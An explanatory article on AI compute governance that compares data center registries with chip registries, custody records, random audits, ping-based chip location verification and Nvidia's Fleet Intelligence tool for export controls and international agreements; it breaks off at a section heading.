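# Registering AI data centers and tracking AI chips: what each reveals to overseers and how the two fit together

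## What a site registry records and what chip tracking records

Registering AI data centers and tracking AI chips are two ways for a government to learn where large-scale AI computing power is and who controls it. A site registry is an official record with one entry per data center, giving its operator, address, capacity and declared chips. Chip tracking means following individual chips after manufacture. It can rest on a chip registry (an official record with one entry per chip), on checks of where each chip is, or on both. Whether a government needs both sites and chips on record, or only one, depends largely on what each record shows when chips move, sit in storage, go into a rebuilt cluster or change hands.

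An AI chip is a high-end processor built for training or running AI models in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. The boundaries of a data center are less obvious. *AI Data Centers*, a public database from the research institute Epoch AI, treats nearby buildings as one data center if they run AI hardware and have the same hardware owner or facility operator. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is within 10 kilometers. These buildings might not be networked together, so a data center is not always a single cluster.

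Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count misleads. Analysts therefore convert any mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This ratio comes from specification sheets, and actual performance can differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

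Overseers care about AI chips because they are physical objects and a handful of companies dominate their supply, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms, in theory without limit. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a 2024 summary of a report by nineteen experts, makes this argument and compares AI training to uranium enrichment. The chips' location does not reveal what they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats locating them as a first step, after which an overseer sets aside facilities too small to matter and checks what the rest are used for.

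### One entry per place, one entry per object

The two specimens below are fictional. They describe a data center and one of the chips inside it.

| Field | Site registry entry |
|---|---|
| Site number | DC-0417 |
| Address | 1 Example Road, Ohio, United States |
| Operator | Northfield Compute |
| Owner of the chips | Northfield Compute |
| Main user | An AI developer that rents the chips |
| Power capacity for computing equipment | 50 megawatts |
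| Declared chips | 20,000 H100s and 10,000 TPUv7s |
| Computing power | 43,000 H100-equivalents (20,000 + 10,000 × 2.3) |
| Date of declaration | September 30, 2026 |

| Field | Chip registry entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | H100-000482 |
| Model and maker | H100, Nvidia |
| Date of manufacture | March 2024 |
| Owner | Northfield Compute |
| Registered location | Site DC-0417 |
| Earlier holders | Server maker, distributor, reseller |
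| Last reported event | Transfer from the reseller, August 12, 2024 |
| Status | In service |

The site entry records 20,000 H100s but doesn't identify individual chips, so it would still be accurate if Northfield swapped 500 of them for 500 other H100s. The chip entries would show the swap if someone reported it, but they don't record the building's power supply or tenant. To find out how much computing power is at the Ohio address, an official would have to add up every chip entry that lists DC-0417 as its location, and the total still wouldn't show whether those chips form one cluster or several.

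A registry needs separate fields for owner, operator and user because they are often different companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use chips they rent from cloud companies. Power and chips also need separate fields because sites differ in how much computing capacity they have per megawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana draws more electricity for computing than any other known AI data center, at 1,037 megawatts, but Epoch AI ranks it third by computing capacity. It has 818,000 H100-equivalents, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1.1 million and draws 946 megawatts.

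Outsiders can compile a fair part of a site list without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI covers 96 sites using satellite imagery and building permits. In September 2026, when Epoch AI covered 86 sites, its *AI data centers* estimated that they accounted for 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Satellite images don't show serial numbers, so a chip's entry in a tracking system has to come from someone who has handled the chip or its paperwork, or from the chip itself.

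### A report and a measurement

A chip registry contains what people have reported. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as a system of unique identifiers that follows each advanced chip from fabrication through deployment to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material. The aim is a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the chip at each step. To maintain such a record, owners would have to report possession, transfer and decommissioning, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

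Location verification is any method of confirming where a chip physically is, and it can be used to check those reports. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech and a high-tech route. In the low-tech route, inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The high-tech route uses attestation, in which the chip sends a reply signed with a secret key stored in it, which identifies the chip. Ping-based location verification times that reply to calculate the farthest the chip could be from trusted servers. Some authors call this method delay-based.

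A registry and chip tracking are each weak alone. Without checks, a single dishonest firm can make a registry inaccurate. Without a registry, a check can show where a chip is, but not who owns it or where it should be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there, but adds that a rough expectation can be enough to raise suspicion. For example, if a very large shipment supposedly went to a building too small to hold it, an inspector can tell that something is wrong without any serial numbers. Comparing two independent records of the same chips and investigating the differences is called reconciliation.

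As of early December 2026, no government or international body keeps a comprehensive public chip registry. In September, Avellar and Grunewald wrote that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, "could establish" one. The Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms for exported chips, was still a bill in mid-November, when Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, described negotiations to include it in the annual defense bill.

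The closest existing equivalent is Fleet Intelligence, software from Nvidia that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. BIS audits use the records. On November 30, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, so the tool covers roughly 1 percent of the stock. Epoch AI had to estimate the total because chip companies do not consistently disclose exact sales.

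### The life of one chip

The table follows a single chip under a hypothetical regime in which all the records exist and everyone reports as required.

| Step | Holder | Site registry | Chip registry | Location verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Chip maker and its contract factories | Nothing | Entry opens | Inspection |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Nothing | Transfer | Inspection |
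| Distribution | Distributor | Nothing | Transfer | Inspection |
| First sale | Reseller | Nothing | Transfer | Inspection |
| Storage | Reseller or buyer, in a warehouse | Nothing, unless the rules cover warehouses | Holder and address | Inspection |
| Use | Data center operator | One more chip in the count | Transfer and new location | Inspection or remote measurement |
| Resale | Second owner | Count falls at one site and may rise at another | Transfer | Remote measurement resumes once the chip is back online |
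| Scrapping | Recycler | Count falls | Entry closes | Inspection of the remains |

The chip supply chain has the fewest participants at its start. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at the advanced sizes, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis assessed a US chip registration policy and estimated that requiring registration at manufacture would need compliance from only two or three American vendors.

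The supply chain then widens, with some customers buying directly from Nvidia and others from server makers such as Dell or Super Micro. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, including Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, but these usually sell through many small resellers around the world. Reporting is hardest to enforce among those resellers. Convergence Analysis found that US law has precedents for making American organizations report transfers of sensitive goods, but none for transfers between two foreign organizations. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow the full paper trail of every chip and propose tracing a random sample.

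Storage leaves a large gap, because a chip in a crate cannot respond to a ping and is not in any data center's count. Epoch AI puts sales by the end of 2025 at 20 million H100-equivalents, with 16 million in operation, assuming that a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to use. The difference of 4 million is more than its best guess for what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined at that date. A longer lag would widen the gap.

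Once the chip is running, all three methods can find it, and their results should agree until it moves. Current US records provide less information than any of the three. BIS has the quantities and end users named in license applications and export filings, which show what a buyer has received over time but not what the buyer has now. However, certain pre-approved foreign data centers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

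Data centers continually replace small numbers of chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the fictional Ohio site would replace 90 of its 20,000 H100s annually. Its declared count would stay at 20,000, but the chip registry would need 180 updates, one for each chip removed and one for each chip installed.

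Scrapping has to be reported accurately, because a scrapped chip left in the registry inflates the total, and a working chip falsely reported as scrapped disappears from it. Chips sold before any registry began would also be missing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that developers can increasingly mix old and new hardware in distributed training, where one model is trained on clusters in several places at once. Older unregistered chips could then push a training run past a legal threshold without the regulator's knowledge. The Cambridge summary predicted a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

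### Export controls, domestic oversight and international agreements

Governments have three distinct reasons to want these records, and the party with a motive to falsify them differs in each.

The main concern in export control is diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user its export terms forbid. Those responsible are mostly private actors, such as smugglers, front companies, and resellers who do little to check their buyers. They can forge documents and hide ownership, but they do not control the exporter's records or American customs filings. Avellar and Grunewald therefore consider a check useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if someone can still evade it.

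Export controls apply most naturally to chips, but a BIS rule in force since November 19, 2026 also depends on facts about sites. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 rates at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, whether they are in one data center or several linked ones.

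Domestic oversight concerns AI developers within a government's jurisdiction. New York opened a registration portal in November 2026 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that they must register by January 1, 2027 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The portal registers companies, not sites or chips. A domestic developer may want to understate its computing power or protect trade secrets, but it is the weakest of the adversaries because it has a known address and much to lose, and the state can compel it to produce documents.

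An international agreement faces the strongest adversary, because the suspected cheater may be a state. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China would verify each other's compliance, and they assume that each side faces a well-resourced government. These two countries have by far the most AI computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. A government that meant to cheat could run the registry, employ the inspectors and instruct the operators, so a national record that is good enough for domestic regulation proves little to a foreign rival.

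The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) tries to solve this by combining sources. Everyone with a cluster above a set size declares it to the national authorities, who compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors. International inspectors spot-check samples of the sales data, and personnel visit sites flagged by other methods. The comparison is most reliable when the declaring state doesn't control the seller's records. Inspectors could use Nvidia's sales records to check a foreign government's declaration of Nvidia chips, but not to check a declaration of Huawei chips that China both makes and installs.

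## The case for tracking chips rather than sites

Scher and Thiergart make the fullest argument for putting chips first, in their November 2024 appendix "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers". They expect a search for data centers to fail against a state willing to spend billions of dollars to break a treaty in secret, because small clusters are easy to hide and most data centers have nothing to do with AI. But AI chips come from a few factories that inspectors could watch.

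### Clusters too small to find

Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 H100s. In a single data center, they would draw about 120 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. Scher and Thiergart worry that a state could use distributed training to split the run across 20 clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and by their count about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Even if splitting the run made it 30 percent more expensive, a government could afford it.

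Small clusters have become harder to spot since 2024, though more slowly than the appendix implies. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, which would cut the 6 megawatts to about 2.3 over two years. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing power to electricity, 5,000 H100-equivalents need about 4.3 megawatts. Both figures are well under the 10 megawatts below which satellites might miss a site, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

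Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI computing power. Scher and Thiergart accept that looking for data centers might work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered, but they are concerned that a determined cheater could build small clusters like these. A state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 chips, they write, "if they have the chips to begin with". A state that can't get untracked chips has nothing to put in its 6-megawatt building, so the difficulty of finding small sites favors chip tracking only if the tracking works.

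### Buildings without AI chips

A list of buildings also covers too much. If a treaty made each country declare every data center above 5 megawatts, Scher and Thiergart expect the list to run to hundreds or thousands of sites. Some would house classified government networks that no state wants foreign inspectors to enter, even though the inspectors would only be looking for AI chips. The appendix cites a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that work other than AI used more than 80 percent of data center power.

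That share is probably lower now. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a January estimate that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. But the share of buildings matters more here than the share of power. Epoch AI found 44 percent of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centers worldwide. Even if AI used most of the industry's electricity, the typical data center would still have no AI chips.

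A site registry can avoid this excess if its rules apply only where there are AI chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under such a rule, the owner of a building without AI chips has nothing to register, whatever the building's size, but an inspector who suspects that it has undeclared chips still has to go in and look.

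Secret sites are a problem for chip tracking too. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in their military data centers. A chip registry could at least show that a defense ministry had received 8,000 chips, though not that they were still in its data center. A rival wouldn't learn of the delivery from a list of data centers that omitted that site.

### A narrow supply chain

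Koopmanschap and Barten list the points at which the production of AI chips depends on one company or a few:

| What AI chips need | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) alone |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), almost all |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, with no alternative at comparable scale |
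| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59. A chip registry could also be limited to state-of-the-art AI chips, which Belfield and several co-authors had earlier estimated make up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips.

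This concentration will probably last for some years. Barnett doubts that anyone will soon make AI chips without enormous factories, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if tracking failed, governments could halt production as a last resort, which is feasible only because there are so few plants. Scher and Thiergart are less sure the concentration would last in a world with superintelligent AI, which might find ways to make advanced chips outside the existing supply chain.

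This argument has held up best of the three, but it only concerns factories. There are so few fabrication plants that a registry could plausibly open an entry for every new chip, but the plants can't control what happens to a chip after it has been resold several times. Barnett judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold and distributed.

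### How a chip registry would work

The basic design comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) by Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard. Shavit wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs at home and to check each other's compliance. That requires a directory of chip owners and a custody record from the factory to the final owner. The most recent holder is responsible for a missing chip, and inspectors check a random sample of chips. An essay in Asterisk magazine drew on Shavit's work and named the approach "Chips-First Regulation". The essay compares the chip registry to existing ones for cars and company shares.

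A chip register needs a way to identify each chip. According to the Asterisk essay, manufacturers already mark advanced AI chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya describes one industry standard, the Electronic Chip ID, which the factory burns permanently into the silicon during testing. It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. The blogger infers from industry practice that TSMC has an archive of such numbers for every AI chip it has made, and asks the company to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of that archive. The numbers would stay secret, but if anyone later altered or deleted an entry, the archive would no longer match the fingerprint.

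Belfield thinks a minimal chip registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chipmakers report production volumes and sales to one registry, while a second database tracks each finished chip. Inspectors would compare the chipmakers' reports with factory logs and customs documents. For example, if a factory's logs show 100,000 chips and the database has only 99,000 entries, 1,000 chips have left the factory without an entry.

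Each sale adds a line to the chip's record. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a nonprofit that would run such a register, would require the buyer to confirm every transfer, because otherwise a seller could name a buyer who never received the chip. Manufacturers would submit the first entry automatically. For example, if a reseller transferred the fictional chip H100-000482 to Northfield Compute in August 2024, the reseller would remain the holder on record until Northfield confirmed that it had the chip.

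A last-holder rule would make the last recorded holder of a chip responsible if it turned up somewhere it shouldn't be. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current US law, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with their chips unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. Exporters must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and they can't deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are also liable. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but a criminal case may require extradition. Under a last-holder rule, the regulator wouldn't need to prove what anyone knew. The company on record would have to produce the chip, a record of a confirmed transfer, or proof that the chip was scrapped.

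Belfield expects this to give every company in the chain a strong incentive to detect and discourage diversion. That seems too optimistic about sellers. Once a buyer has confirmed the transfer, the seller is no longer the last holder, so sellers have more reason to get a signature than to check who signed. If the buyer is a shell company without assets, it has nothing to lose from the penalty. The existing duty to investigate warning signs would have to stay in force alongside the new rule.

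Random audits make the system affordable. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a calculation for catching tampered devices in a production batch, and it works equally well for missing chips. If an auditor checks each registered chip with probability p, and n chips are missing, then:

chance of picking at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

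| Chips missing | Auditor checks 1 in 1,000 | Auditor checks 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | More than 99.9% |

An audit of one chip in a thousand would almost certainly include at least one from a missing cluster of 5,000, but it would usually miss the loss of a few servers. Belfield notes that this suits the purpose, because a frontier training run takes a great many chips. These odds assume that the holder can't predict the sample and that the auditor can tell when a chip is missing. They also apply only to chips in the registry, since the sample is drawn from its entries.

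The proposed uses of a chip registry have expanded since 2023. Shavit's directory would have shown a regulator who held the chips. Belfield's version supports a treaty under which states without approved AI oversight could not import advanced chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a registry to help governments pause AI development, and they want customs officers to seize undeclared chips. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten described the strictest version, in which governments follow every new chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility, presume that any transfer outside the system is forbidden, and stop production at any plant they can't track.

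Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include a registry of chip locations. Six of the eight include satellite surveillance, so most proposals to track chips also involve searching for sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates registries as feasible in the near term, and Scher and Thiergart think one could be ready in less than a year.

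### Chips sold before the registry

Aarne and Petrie propose a census to register the millions of chips sold before a registry opens. It would start from chip makers' sales records and any existing government registries. They think it could reach very high coverage relatively easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of the chips, house them in a limited number of large data centers and already have to keep records for export control.

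The ownership figures largely support this. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A census could cover that share by asking those five companies. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. (They write "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents.) Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

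Epoch AI reached 78 percent as an outsider, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. A government that could demand invoices should do better, but it would still struggle with smuggled chips, which Epoch AI does not explicitly include in its estimate for China. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may lack the formal records that financial investigators and supply-chain analysts rely on. Aarne and Petrie concede that a census also could not prove that a government has no secret data center.

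High coverage can also leave many chips unaccounted for. If a census found 99 percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 200,000 would be missing, enough for two of the 100,000-chip training runs in Scher and Thiergart's example. Aarne and Petrie find this tolerable because they expect the missing amount to be comparable to other marginal sources of computing power, such as gaming chips. Barnett is more worried, because a hidden training run depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, and a small share of a very large stock may be enough.

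Their disagreement depends on what the rules are supposed to prevent. If the aim is to oversee whoever is at the frontier, which Aarne and Petrie believe is probably sufficient, old untracked chips matter less every year, because they age while the best AI systems need ever more computing power. If the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, an old untracked cluster becomes more dangerous for as long as it runs, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level with fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of a threefold improvement per year, at which a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

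On either view, delay makes the census harder, because every chip sold without an entry before the agreement begins is one more to find. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if governments kept all new chips inside the system, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

### Chips made in China

The supply-chain argument is about TSMC, its suppliers and its customers. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, is still small by comparison. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2 percent of the United States' 6.89 million.

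Leaving out Huawei's chips in China hardly matters for export controls, since they are not American exports, but it matters a great deal for a treaty. Even if a B300 counted as only one H100, though it is considerably faster, Huawei's output for 2026 would fill between 12 and 32 clusters of 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical cheater needs 20 such clusters. Huawei's chips are also a growing part of what a rival would most want to check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated performance, after official Nvidia exports paused. Nvidia was then preparing to sell its H200 there, which could narrow the gap.

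The argument for tracking chips first applies to most of the world's AI chips, but least well to China's. Belfield could base a registry on the cooperation of the United States and its allies because, in 2024, they made all of the latest AI chips. A registry for a treaty with China would need inspectors in Chinese factories, on the same terms as in Taiwanese ones. The treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It has an article on this, and its commentary, *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, treats manufacturing equipment more strictly than chips. This is because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that joined the treaty, built up a chip industry and then withdrew could keep producing chips for many years.

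China would have its own reasons to doubt the records. nacicankaya suggests that TSMC's archive could serve as a baseline that doesn't require the United States and China to trust each other, since TSMC belongs to neither, but Chinese officials may not see a Taiwanese company as neutral. According to the Asterisk essay, Taiwan would go along with an American oversight plan almost automatically, which is what would worry them. A fingerprint published now would be harder to dismiss than one published during treaty negotiations.

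### When sites are enough

Scher and Thiergart conclude that an international agreement would benefit from monitoring both data center construction and chips, and that monitoring chips is more reliable. For domestic rules, which are less adversarial, they say that "focusing on data centers may be sufficient". An AI company regulated by its own government can't easily build 20 secret clusters, and its employees might report it.

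Aarne and Petrie would also register both chips and data centers. Inspectors would visit registered data centers at random to look for unregistered AI chips, which a chip registry alone can't reveal.

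## How well a chip's location can be verified

Most proposals for remotely checking whether a chip is at its registered address rely on ping-based location verification, which times a signed reply from the chip. GPS would be more precise but is poorly suited to AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that satellite signals often can't get through data center walls and that an owner can fake them.

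### Timing a signed reply

The method needs landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known positions. Avellar and Grunewald would put them in or near the major data center hubs. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge containing a fresh random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the chip it meant to reach.
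4. The server converts the elapsed time into the farthest distance at which the chip could be.

Since nobody can predict the random number, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The conversion in the last step is:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The distance is divided by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Light moves through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the signal has covered at most 200 kilometers, so the chip is within 100 kilometers of the server. Radio signals travel faster, at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond. A cautious regulator would assume that speed and get a limit of 150 kilometers from the same measurement.

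How fast a chip must reply depends on which location the regulator wants to rule out. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so if a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in less than 38 milliseconds over fiber, it isn't in Shanghai. A chip in Taipei is harder to verify because the Chinese city of Fuzhou is only about 250 kilometers away, and a reply must arrive within 2.5 milliseconds to rule it out.

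Real replies take longer than the distance alone requires. Cables don't run in straight lines, routers hold data in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the bound on the chip's distance. The table shows the effect for a chip connected by 50 kilometers of fiber to a landmark in Taipei.

| Extra delay | Round-trip time | Farthest possible distance | Rules out Fuzhou (250 km)? | Rules out Shanghai (690 km)? |
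|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 ms | 50 km | Yes | Yes |
| 1 ms | 1.5 ms | 150 km | Yes | Yes |
| 3 ms | 3.5 ms | 350 km | No | Yes |
| 10 ms | 10.5 ms | 1,050 km | No | No |

An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. To reduce random delay, the server can repeat the ping and keep the shortest time. With several landmarks, each measurement places the chip within a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

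*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of whether round-trip times can verify the location of a chip in a cloud data center. The researchers used public measurement servers with published coordinates and checked whether the times fitted the chip's true site and 11 false ones around the world. The times were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the false ones, but the other two remained possible.

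The same test shows that the landmarks' locations also need checking. Of the 169 probes that responded, one appeared to be far away but had a round trip of less than a millisecond, which is impossible over that distance. Its operator had registered the wrong location. Relying on that location would have ruled out the chip's true position, so the researchers looked for the position that agreed with the most measurements and discarded the outlier.

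According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organization at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. A signal in fiber travels that distance and back in 0.32 milliseconds. A circle with that radius covers about twice the area of Greater London.

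This is usually enough for export controls, which depend mainly on which country a chip is in. It isn't enough to confirm an entry in a site registry, because a circle with a 32-kilometer radius could contain several data centers. A ping could show that the fictional chip H100-000482 was in the right part of Ohio, but not that it was at site DC-0417.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that precision can be very high if the landmark is very near the chip. With a landmark in the same building, a round trip of 0.01 milliseconds would put the chip within 1 kilometer. But that leaves the chip almost no time to compute a signature. The regulator would also have to send people to every data center to install a landmark and make sure that nobody moved it.

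### Why the secret key matters

A ping measures the distance to whatever holds the chip's secret key. If someone copied the key, another computer near the landmark could answer in the chip's place, with correct timing and a valid signature, even if the chip were on another continent. The location check is therefore no more reliable than the protection around the key, however many landmarks a regulator builds.

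Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), warn that adversaries with physical access to a chip could extract its key. An owner has physical access for as long as the chip is in use. Tee and Happel instead propose identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint, a set of measurable traits that nobody can read out of the chip's memory as they could a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests.

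Those tests are far from what a chip registry would need. A method that is right 99.9 percent of the time would still misidentify 1,000 chips in a million. The fingerprint would also have to stay recognizable as the chip aged. And it would have to be measured as part of the timed exchange. Otherwise, a different machine could respond to the timing test while the registered chip supplied the fingerprint from somewhere else.

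The other remedy is to protect the key better. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a tamper-resistant secure processor for AI chips, called a FlexHEG. Location verification needs the processor only to prove the chip's identity reliably, but the physical defenses around the key would make the result much more trustworthy than anything based on existing chips. Scher and Thiergart expect that adding location verification to a FlexHEG would take less than a year. They also note that a strong FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because an overseer could enforce rules on the chip remotely, wherever it was.

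For chips without such a processor, Scher and Thiergart rate ping-based tracking as highly feasible but relatively imprecise, and estimate that it would take two to four years. They are less confident about the firmware, the built-in software that would run the check. H100s appear to have some protection against reinstalling older firmware, but they think it is probably not secure enough. If it isn't, governments might need new chips.

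*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is more optimistic. It found that a software-only solution seemed feasible in the near future and relatively cheap. Much of the difference comes from the adversary each pair had in mind. Brass and Aarne wrote about smugglers, who would lose some of their profit if they had to break into thousands of chips one by one, while Scher and Thiergart wrote about states, which may have their own chip laboratories.

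### What Nvidia's software does

Fleet Intelligence, the Nvidia tool that now monitors more than 100,000 chips, began as a way for data center operators to manage their own equipment. According to a May 2026 Nvidia blog post, the operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that streams data on the chips' power, temperature, use and errors to a cloud service run by Nvidia.

The software also checks the chips' integrity once a day, or when the operator asks. The agent obtains measurements of the chip's configuration, signed with certificates held on the chip, and sends them to Nvidia. A separate service compares them with the values that genuine, unaltered firmware should produce, and returns a pass or a fail. A pass proves that the chip is authentic and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but not where the chip is.

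Nvidia's tool locates chips using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia told Wccftech that the tool indicates which country a chip is operating in. That is enough to answer the basic question in export control, but an inspector trying to find a particular building would need a much more precise location.

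Fleet Intelligence's signed checks work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but only without those checks. The operator of the fictional Ohio site could therefore use the tool to list its 20,000 H100s, but an auditor would get no signed proof of which chips they were. This appears to be a limit of the product and not of the H100. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026), refers to a demonstration of delay-based verification on H100s.

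Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that the software was optional when Nvidia first described it in December 2025. A smuggler would have declined to use it. The requirement that Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 closes part of this gap, but it applies only to companies outside the United States that rent out chips, so it doesn't cover a front company that claims to want chips for its own use. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. Martin reports that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that products are still where they are allowed to be.

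Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* quotes an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Fleet Intelligence monitors less than a quarter of that number.

### CSET's comparison of methods
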